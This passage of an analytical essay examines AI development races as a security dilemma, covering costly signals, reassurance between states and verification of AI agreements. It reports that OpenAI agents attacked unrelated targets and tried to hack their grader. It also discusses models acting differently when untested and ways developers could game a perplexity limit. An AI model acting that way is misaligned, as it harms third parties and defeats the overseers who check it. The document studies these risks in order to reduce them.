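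If profit drives much of the competition, "arms race" may be the wrong name for it. Scharre, a defence analyst, uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which rivals of roughly equal strength push each other into abnormal increases in military spending. Such spending normally grows 4–5% a year, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10% and may reach 25%. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. AI spending has grown enormously since, but Scharre had already argued that counting private investment would weaken the case for calling it an arms race, because most of that money doesn't go into weapons.

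Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is more accurate than "arms race". If one army automates its weapons so that they react faster, its rival has to do the same, and both may end up in a war too fast for people to control. Regulators addressed a similar problem in automated stock trading by introducing circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can impose a pause on two armies. Scharre also warns that believing in an arms race could lead armed forces to skip safety tests.

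Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, rejected the term "arms race" for a different reason in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for *Time*. A country can win an arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI. She imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far bank. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person thinks his neighbour might sprint and that he could sprint more carefully himself. Tan calls this reasoning benevolent preemption. Grace's argument counts against racing, but it doesn't remove the security dilemma, because each person on the ice still fears what the others will do.

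### When good intentions are not enough

A rival can also be dangerous without wanting power or money. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

Their argument starts from how developers make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well. Nobody writes in the model's goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same scores. Their main comparison is to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence whose goals differed slightly from what its makers intended would have reasons to take resources that people need, and the ability to take them. Developers couldn't learn by trial and error, because they would not survive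 the first serious failure.

Amodei disagrees, writing that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The weakest step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the claim that training will almost certainly miss its target. Many goals fit the same scores, but that doesn't show how likely a dangerous one is. Their point about having no second chance is harder to answer, because tests on weaker systems may not show how a much stronger one would behave.

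One recent failure shows why it is important to assess a developer's motives separately from its competence. In his September essay, Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The incident doesn't show that OpenAI wanted this behavior. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which makes it harder to argue that control problems are mainly a Chinese danger.

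The table combines the two questions: what a developer wants, and whether it can control what it builds.

| | Can control its AI | Can't control its AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Would hold back if its rivals did** | Harmless to rivals that hold back. Racing against it or attacking it is needless. | Dangerous by accident. Rivals are right to be alarmed, but wrong if they think it hostile. |
| **Wants to dominate** | Dangerous on purpose. Rivals that fear its aims have understood it. | Dangerous in both ways. It may cause a catastrophe before it can conquer anyone. |

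Misperception of intent fully explains needless conflict only in the top left case. In the top right case, it explains why rivals choose a bad response. If Alder's managers thought Birch was hostile, they might try to beat or sabotage it instead of sharing a safety method or warning it about a fault in its tests. In the bottom row, trusting the rival is the more dangerous mistake.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no one could control a superintelligence built with present methods. A government that believed them would want to stop Birch's project however kind Birch's managers were. If every government believed them, they would not race to build one, since nobody would gain by finishing first. But if only some did, one of them might demand a worldwide halt because it feared extinction, and an unconvinced rival could again misread its intent and think it was trying to protect its own lead.

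### Telling a spiral from a case for deterrence

In *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (2009), Shiping Tang, a political scientist at Fudan University, strictly defined the dilemma by three essential conditions: anarchy, no malign intentions on either side, and some accumulation of power, including power that a state could use to attack. By malign intentions he means a plan to achieve security or other goals by deliberately threatening others, not just a desire for power or profit.

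By Tang's definition, two companies under one effective government aren't in a security dilemma. Two states are in one only if neither has malign intentions, but neither can be sure of the other's. Booth and Wheeler's definition depends on leaders' doubt, so it describes how the situation looks to them. Tang's is better for explaining a conflict afterwards, when historians know more about what each side wanted. It also covers two well-meaning developers that can't control their AI, even though proof of good intentions wouldn't make either of them safe.

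Leaders have to act before historians can settle whether a rival was dangerous. Glaser argues in *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) that many states are both insecure and greedy, meaning that they want to expand for reasons other than safety. Russia, for example, may believe that Ukraine belongs to it and also feel threatened by NATO. Restraint alone would tempt such a state, while threats alone would frighten it and could make it harder to deter. Glaser thinks NATO may have both alarmed Russia and left Ukraine unprotected by raising the possibility of Ukrainian membership without granting it. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it announced that it meant to dominate the field but guarded its models badly.

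Glaser advises combining a strong deterrent with as little threat as possible, by favouring defensive forces, some unilateral restraint and agreements that limit offensive weapons. Glaser (1992) noted in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that the same policy can make sense when a state doesn't know which kind of rival it faces. An invented example shows why. The numbers are Alder's losses, so lower is better.

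| Alder's policy | Loss if the rival is only frightened | Loss if the rival wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten | 8 | 2 |
| Concede | 0 | 20 |
| Defend itself and offer mutual limits | 2 | 5 |

If the chance that the rival wants to dominate is 22%, threatening has an expected loss of about 6.7, conceding 4.4 and the mixed policy 2.7. The mixed policy is best whenever that chance is between about 12% and 67%, so Alder can choose it without settling what its rival wants. But the mixed policy needs defences that work without frightening anyone. If its losses were 6 against a rival that doesn't want to dominate and 15 against one that does, instead of 2 and 5, it would never be the best choice.

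Sometimes no such defences exist. Glaser thinks oceans and nuclear weapons should make the United States and China secure in their homelands, but that even purely defensive weapons in Taiwan threaten China, because they make it harder for Beijing to prevent the island's independence. An AI lead may pose the same problem, because a lead large enough to guarantee one country's safety could destroy another country's. As Glaser argued in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), building up can still be rational if it is the best way for a state to protect itself.

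A rival's response to a small, reversible concession is useful evidence of its intent. Suppose Washington eased one restriction on chip exports that it could quickly restore. If Chinese developers then spent longer on testing, or their government accepted a matching limit, that would favour the spiral reading. If Beijing took the chips and demanded more, the case for deterrence would be stronger. However, Chinese companies might also speed up just to win customers. To separate fear from profit, analysts could check whether a company's releases follow security crises or its competitors' product launches.

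Knowing what a rival builds beyond its defensive needs would also help. In his 1992 article, Glaser distinguished offensive forces that a state needs for defence from optional ones, which are better evidence of hostile aims. Even so, a state may acquire optional forces to trade away in negotiations. A programme to repair vulnerable networks is consistent with fear, but a large programme to disable other countries' power grids would suggest ambition more than fear if the rival continued it after securing its own networks.

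A plan for expansion is also evidence of greed if it came before any outside threat, but suggests fear if it grew after each new restriction. Proof that a rival wants to expand therefore doesn't show why it wants to. Glaser pointed out that even if Germany deliberately sought war in 1914, this would refute the spiral model only if its leaders weren't driven by insecurity. An American analyst who found a secret Chinese superintelligence project would still have to ask whether Beijing had started it to dominate others or because it expected Washington to dominate.

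A developer with a comfortable lead reveals more about its intentions than one that is behind, because it has less reason to hurry out of fear. Chinese observers would have some reason to believe American companies if those companies used their lead for longer tests, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei say they should, and less reason if they used it to train the next model sooner.

None of these observations would permanently establish a rival's character. Glaser also argued that a state's military policy can shift the balance of power inside its adversary. Chinese officials who want a joint slowdown may be competing with others who want to win, and American threats could influence which group Xi listens to.

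## How can a careful developer make its intentions believable?

Officials who favour a joint slowdown have to give their colleagues a reason to trust the other side. A promise is a poor reason, because a rival that intends to race will also promise restraint. In the stag hunt between Alder and Birch, Alder does better if Birch holds back, whatever Alder plans to do. Alder's managers would therefore promise to test their models properly whether they were careful or reckless, so the promise should not change Birch's estimate of how likely Alder is to be careful.

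Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. To be believed, Alder needs a costly signal, an action that a careful developer would take but a reckless one would lose too much by imitating.

### What a signal has to cost

Suppose a careful Alder would gain 5 from Birch's trust, because both companies could then finish their tests. A reckless Alder would gain only 3, the value of a short head start over a rival that has relaxed. Alder can take some step that costs the same in either case. It will take the step if it is careful and the cost is at most 5, and it will refuse if it is reckless and the cost is more than 3. The step therefore tells Birch which type it faces if

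gain to a reckless developer < cost ≤ gain to a careful developer.

At a cost of 4, only a careful developer would pay, since it would end up 1 better off and a reckless one would end up 1 worse off. At a cost of 2 both types would pay, and at 6 neither would, so Birch could not tell them apart.

If a reckless Alder could use Birch's trust to gain a decisive strategic advantage worth 50, it would accept a loss of up to 50 to keep Birch calm. A careful Alder would still accept no more than 5. A signal that a reckless Alder would not imitate would have to involve a loss above 50, which a careful Alder would not accept either, so no signal of this kind exists.

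Alder may be able to show that it is careful by taking a step that would hurt a reckless developer more. For example, a careful developer that opened its test records to inspectors might lose 4 in leaked secrets, while a reckless one might lose 60 because the inspectors would find the tests it had skipped. The careful developer would agree to the inspection, since 4 is less than the 5 it gains, and the reckless one would refuse.

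Few real signals separate careful developers from reckless ones so cleanly, but an imperfect signal can still help. Suppose Birch's managers start with a 20% chance that Alder is reckless, and 90% of careful developers but only 30% of reckless ones would take some step. Seeing Alder take it lowers their estimate to about 8%. If Alder doesn't take it, the estimate rises to about 64%. A careful company that can't send the usual signal may therefore look worse than it did before anyone started sending it.

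### Reassuring a rival that fears conquest

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call such a use "trampling", and they want to keep governments that fear it from launching a preventive attack. They use a scheme from the political scientist Kai Quek to sort the costs a state could take on to make its restraint believable. The scheme classifies each cost by when the state incurs it and whether the state's later conduct changes its size.

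| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Money spent at once on a joint safety project |
| Installment | Later | No | The yearly upkeep of that project |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state gets some of it back | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |

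In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival must choose whether to attack first. Suppose war would leave each side 10 worse off, and trampling the rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. Preventing the war is then worth 10 to a restrained government and 60 to an aggressive one, which could trample its rival later. A sunk cost would have to exceed 60 to deter the aggressive government from bearing it, but the restrained one would also rather fight than bear a cost that large. Installment costs fail for the same reason. However large a cost a government bears to show goodwill, its rival can reply that an aggressor would have borne a larger one.

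Tying hands works differently, because a restrained government never incurs the penalty for trampling. If that penalty is at least 50, an aggressive government also does better to keep its promise. Both kinds of government would agree to the penalty to avoid a war, so the rival still wouldn't know which kind it faced, but it would have less need to know. Agreeing to the penalty distinguishes the two kinds only in special cases, such as when an aggressive government would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused while others caught up.

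Patell and Guest doubt that any ordinary penalty would be large enough, because a promise made today has to bind a state that may later be far richer and stronger. They call this the power-shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other states usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need those dealings. Breaking the promise would still harm its reputation, but that harm alone would probably be too small to make the promise believable.

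Patell and Guest's type-shift problem is that leaders change, and a leader who is restrained today may become less so when dominance is within reach. In their model, the rival keeps the peace only if the chance of such a change is no higher than its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If it would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, it will tolerate a chance of at most 10%. Patell and Guest present this as a danger to tied hands too, but in their model a penalty larger than the prize would also restrain an aggressive successor, so the problem is more serious for signals that rely on the current leaders' good character.

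Reassurance is much easier if the rival also doubts that the developer will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a Chinese planner would tolerate a 10% chance that the United States gains such an advantage and abuses it. The planner sees a 30% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, and a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it. The chance of an American advantage is then 15%, so the planner can accept peace even if there is a two-thirds chance that Washington would abuse it. If the planner were certain that the United States would get the advantage, the highest acceptable chance of abuse would be 10%. Patell and Guest add that the advantage might be temporary, in which case the promise has to hold only until others catch up. But an intelligence explosion in American data centres could remove the planner's doubts within months, so a government that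 relies on those doubts should start its reassurance early.

Patell and Guest suggest a penalty that doesn't depend on voters. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. A deposit of money would be weaker, because Washington could wait to get the money back before breaking its word, and sums that look large today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI. A state powerful enough to overpower its rival might also be able to retake the chips, although it would have to do both at once.

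A "foreclosure guarantee" would go further and make trampling impossible or very difficult. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that refused to help conquer another country, or weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Even a model that reliably refused such requests might help invent a dangerous technology or design a successor without the same limits. Developers would also find it harder to correct a model if they had deliberately made part of its behaviour permanent.

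Washington could soon take more modest measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Patell and Guest think several of these together might work where one would not. They also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons, though meant to reassure a rival, might frighten it by suggesting that such weapons are coming.

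### The first delay of Claude

AI companies had already been sending their own signals. In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used the same four kinds of cost to examine some of them in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One of their cases was Anthropic's delay in releasing its first model.

Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Imbrie and colleagues interpreted the delay as a costly signal of restraint and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused among competitors.

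In hindsight, the delay was very expensive, because ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history and Anthropic might have been first. But a signal's credibility depends on what the sender expected to lose, and few people in mid-2022 expected a chatbot to be worth so much. Even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview". A reckless start-up might have waited too, if it had too few chips to serve many customers. Rivals also had little chance to respond to Anthropic's restraint while it lasted, because the company didn't explain its decision in *Core Views on AI Safety* until the month it released Claude.

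OpenAI had also held back a model. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent months testing it, and released it in March 2023 with a long document about its risks. Imbrie and colleagues counted the document as a signal of care, but thought that the launch of ChatGPT had largely overshadowed it. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT while it was still testing GPT-4, and observers saw the launch as the start of a race.

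Toner was on OpenAI's board. According to the New York Times, Altman complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's, and told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as academic research. She later said Altman had misled other directors to get her off the board. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left. By her account, the directors had already been discussing his dismissal, so the paper was at most one cause among several.

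Altman had some reason to be annoyed, because American regulators were investigating OpenAI at the time and could use a director's criticism against it. The quarrel also shows why it is hard to find someone to judge such signals. As a director, Toner knew more about OpenAI than most outsiders, but her position also made her verdict look like disloyalty to OpenAI and help for another company.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

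Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause in February 2026, which gave rivals a reason to discount its later promises. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development. Each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its own employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have gained much less because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models available then.

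Until someone writes the terms, a company gives up almost nothing by supporting the last two steps, so a reckless developer could have welcomed the plan as readily as Altman and Musk did. The first step was a better test because a company could take it alone, and Anthropic committed to it at once. A month later, OpenAI had not announced a plan for embedded evaluators, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, however, OpenAI had let METR examine thousands of logs.

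Anthropic already published long reports about its models, but it wrote them itself. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

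METR's six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand the removal of certain kinds of information, such as customer data or model architecture details, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

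Such access would probably hurt a reckless company more than a careful one, because the reckless company has more to hide. METR, for example, had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a company that only wanted good publicity would not have wanted that finding in print.

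Rivals still see only part of what the evaluators see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Karpf argued in September that the arrangement would fail. Amodei had compared it to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf thought voluntary evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed. If Anthropic paid them, they would depend on it, and if they earned far less than its engineers, they would apply for jobs there. He also quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who objected that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority whenever it liked.

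The October terms partly address this. IT之家 reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their staff. The pay gap remains, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement. But everyone would notice if it expelled its evaluators after a critical report, so inviting them in has slightly limited its freedom to do that. A reckless company could make the same invitation and count on six people missing things, but it would run a real risk of one of its own staff telling them where to look.

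### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced several measures, including holding back Anthropic's next generation of models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists them. The table adds a judgement of what a company gives up by taking each measure and how a reckless company might fake it.

| Measure | Likely cost to Anthropic | How a reckless company could imitate it |
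|---|---|---|
| Putting off the main training of its next models from November until at least January | Six weeks, in a race where American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart | Give safety as the reason for a delay that late chips or unfinished software had caused |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Lost sales | Keep using the unreleased models to speed up its own research |
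| Moving more than 100 people, some of them senior leaders of capability work, to alignment, security and safeguards | Slower capability research | Give staff new titles and assign them work that serves both purposes |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models | Two weeks of faster research for each such model | Ignore the rule in private |

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", which is reasonable if Anthropic's lead is only a few months. He also said that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. An extension would be better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the original announcement, because by then the company would have its new protections in place and be more tempted to start the training run. METR could also check from inside the company whether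 the run had been ready to begin in November, which would rule out the simplest way of faking the delay.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for every developer. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that cites Reuters, reports that he proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced four frontier models a year, Anthropic's rule would keep the newest model out of research for 56 days of the year, and the proposed law would do so for 240 to 360 days. A careful developer might choose a short wait for itself but support a long one for everyone, because it will slow down fully only if its rivals do. A reckless developer could also adopt the short wait, but it would try to keep the long one from becoming law.

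Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to other news or hoping that a law would slow Anthropic's competitors. Either way, the rise is not evidence that they expected the delay to hurt the company.

Rivals did not visibly match it. Constantin notes that a day earlier Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini models, while OpenAI's leaders responded to the wider problem by proposing industry-wide limits on capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's example pushes other companies to be safer and to go faster, and that this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also writes that the company sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't,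 and is sometimes forced to act in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Outsiders can infer little about a company's motives from a forced choice, which makes it hard to read Anthropic's record as a series of signals.

### Does the leader gain most from a slowdown?

Karpf's broadest charge was that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already winning, and that Anthropic would revise them if they became an obstacle. Amodei had lent this charge some support in September, when he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That assurance may help the plan win support in Washington, but it makes the plan a poor example of a costly signal, because he was telling rivals that his side would give up nothing.

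Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose Alder is three months ahead of Birch and both start working at half speed. Birch would need six months to reach Alder's present level instead of three, so the slowdown would double Alder's lead in time. If they instead agreed not to go beyond Alder's present level, Birch would catch up in three months and the lead would disappear. A leader that accepted such a cap would give its rivals much better evidence of good faith.

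Anthropic's waiting rule lies between these cases. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would restrict the leader more often than a company trying to catch up. But Amodei also wants the United States to hold firm on export controls, which would slow China further while American companies took their time. The charge is therefore stronger coming from Beijing than from OpenAI or Google.

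Amodei's position on state laws is harder to attribute to self-interest. Many AI companies want a federal law that stops states from passing stricter ones. In his November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says a federal safety law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken the right to sue AI companies for harm. These positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and lawsuits, although the leaked draft bill that the Future of Life Institute criticised suggests the opposite.

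The Race to the Top makes a developer's intentions harder to judge, because it works by making safe practices profitable. Anthropic's investor presentation in October already gave a lot of space to its safety measures. As a safe practice becomes more profitable, adopting it reveals less about a company's motives, because a reckless company would adopt it for the money. Mowshowitz sees a similar distortion in recruitment, where candidates may praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If the strategy succeeds, the industry may become safer while its members learn less about one another's motives, and a company that wants to prove its good faith will have to do something that is still against its commercial interest.

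## Can verification and communication remove the uncertainty?

Alder's decision depends on how likely Birch is to hold back, whatever Birch's reasons. In one of the earlier examples, restraint made sense for Alder only if that chance was at least 92%, and its managers put the chance that Birch was careful at 78%. Suppose careful developers always hold back, and inspections would lead two in three reckless ones to do the same for fear of getting caught. The chance that Birch will hold back then rises to 78% + (22% × 2/3), or about 93%. Alder can then hold back too, even though its managers are no more confident that Birch is careful.

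### Why rivals refuse inspections

Governments seldom agree to arms control, even though arms races waste a lot of money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains this as a trade-off between transparency and security, an explanation that Katzke and Futerman apply to superintelligence. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, or neither side can trust the agreement, but what they see may also help an enemy. If inspections would reveal too much, a government may prefer to pay for the arms race.

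Suppose a joint slowdown would be worth 10 to each government. A government that cheated would gain 20 if it got away with it and lose 20 if inspectors caught it, so inspectors must catch at least half of all cheating to make it pointless. Inspections that caught everything would leak secrets worth 16, and inspections half as thorough would leak half as much. At the 50% minimum, each government would lose secrets worth 8, which is less than the slowdown is worth, so both would accept. But if full inspections would leak secrets worth 24, even the minimum would leak secrets worth 12, and there would be no agreement even though both governments wanted the slowdown.

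One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors wanted to enter the buildings of Saddam Hussein's security services, because Iraq could have hidden weapons documents there. The same visits could show an enemy how he protected himself. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of their buildings. The Soviet Union had a similar problem during the "missile gap" scare. Inspectors could have calmed the Americans by reporting that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to launch, but the inspections would also have revealed where those missiles were.

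An inspector in a frontier data centre might learn how the developer trains its models, where its defences against theft are weak, and which cooling plant a saboteur could target. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows this trade-off between companies. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic said it had kept most of the key evidence out of the public version because the evidence could help other developers accelerate.

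That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up a laboratory's work would be useful to anyone who wanted to copy it. But the result was that rivals learned the alarming conclusion without the evidence they needed to judge it for themselves. (Since knowing how close a race is can make it more dangerous, publishing the speed-up carried some risk as well.)

METR had at least seen the evidence, so a reader who trusts METR can rely on its judgement. Managers at another American company might trust it, but a Chinese ministry has less reason to trust an American nonprofit whose evaluators work inside Anthropic.

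Arms control experts have tried to do without a trusted intermediary. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international officials developed equipment that would measure a sealed container of nuclear material and show only a green or red light. Both sides would have to examine the equipment beforehand, because the owner worries that it leaks secrets and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it. The owner would then know that the inspectors had learned nothing else. A comparable device for AI would report only whether a computation had stayed within an agreed limit. In the example above, if the device reduced the leaks under full inspection from 24 to 8, both governments would accept any level of inspection.

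### What inspectors could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, examines several possible agreements. What inspectors would have to see depends on what an agreement limits.

| What a rival wants to know | What could show it | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing capacity a developer has | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales, site visits | What the chips are doing |
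| Whether a training run kept to its limits | Records made by the chips, which inspectors check by repeating parts of the run | Work on chips that keep no records |
| Whether a developer followed its safety procedures | Test logs, staff interviews, evaluators inside the company | Whether the tests were good enough |
| Whether there is a hidden project | Intelligence, whistleblowers, missing chips | A small project that none of these reveals |

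Computing capacity is the easiest to check today. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly what 60,000 American homes use. Katzke and Futerman think that monitoring such sites partly avoids the trade-off, because rivals can already see them from space and so would learn nothing new. They also suggest keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that visitors to one would learn nothing about the other.

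Checking a training run requires the developer's cooperation. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep its data, its code and copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and see whether the fingerprints matched. If the developer had lied about 5% of the stretches, repeating 60 of them would expose the lie about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The inspectors would have to work somewhere the data and code could not leak. They would also need a reliable count of chips, because a developer could train a forbidden model on unregistered ones.

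Some chips can already prove cryptographically what software they are running. But engineers designed this feature mainly to protect customers who rent chips remotely, whereas under a treaty the likely cheater is the chip's owner, who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment forge these proofs. Inspectors would therefore need seals, cameras or better chips before they could rely on the proofs.

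In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed using six largely independent layers of verification together. One is security built into the chips, two are separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

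Several weak methods can be persuasive together. Suppose Alder's government thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch's government has a hidden project, and each of three independent methods would find such a project half the time. If all three find nothing and none gives false alarms, the chance falls to about 1.4%. With six methods it falls to about 0.2%. The chance never reaches zero, and the calculation holds only if the methods miss projects independently of each other. Methods that start from a chip register would all miss smuggled chips that don't appear in it, so three such methods would provide little more evidence than one.

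Safety procedures are in some ways easier to check than hidden projects. A log can show that a company tested a model for six months, and a fingerprint of the weights can show that the released model is the one it tested. Neither shows that the tests measured the right things, or that the model would behave the same way when it did not detect that it was being tested.

None of these methods shows motive directly. Birch might pass every inspection because its managers are careful, afraid of getting caught, or short of chips. The reason may not matter for an agreement that lasts as long as the inspections do, but it would matter a great deal if Birch were about to become strong enough to expel the inspectors.

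### What should a limit measure?

Verification also needs a rule precise enough to check. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change as safeguards improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

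Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This is the same score it would get by choosing among four equally likely words each time. An inspector could measure perplexity with little computation on newly written text that no developer had seen, so a model could not do well by memorising the text.

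Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers usually want their models to look strong on a test, whereas a limit gives them a reason to make a model look weak. For example, a developer could make a model spread its probabilities more evenly, which would raise its perplexity without changing which answers it ranked first. An inspector who had the model could correct for this simple trick.

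Kaplan's other objection, that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, is harder to fix. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and it can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Developers would therefore have a reason to focus on improvements that the limit would not measure. A reckless company could raise the same objections to delay any limit, so Anthropic's good faith should be judged by whether it helps to produce a measure that would restrict its own models.

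In the same reply, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the most capable models can apparently fall below the threshold meant to identify them.

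Algorithmic progress is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to monitor AI by its computing power. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then occupy 100,000 chips for about a month. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If that continued, a developer could reach the same capability in a month with about 17,000 chips after one year, 2,800 after two and 460 after three. A satellite could find the largest of these projects, but the smallest would fit in an ordinary office building.

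Lowering the threshold sixfold every year would keep up with improving algorithms, but inspectors would soon be examining a huge number of harmless projects. Katzke and Futerman's case for optimism about verification is weaker now than it was in 2024. Much of it relied on the assumption that a superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, and they acknowledged that better algorithms could make control harder.

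Computing power still matters, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and AI agents that do research need chips too. A limit on a developer's total number of chips could therefore slow its progress even if a limit on each training run did not. Inspectors would have to account for thousands of small experiments as well as one big run, which would bring them closer to the secrets developers most want to keep.

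### A pact without a speed limit

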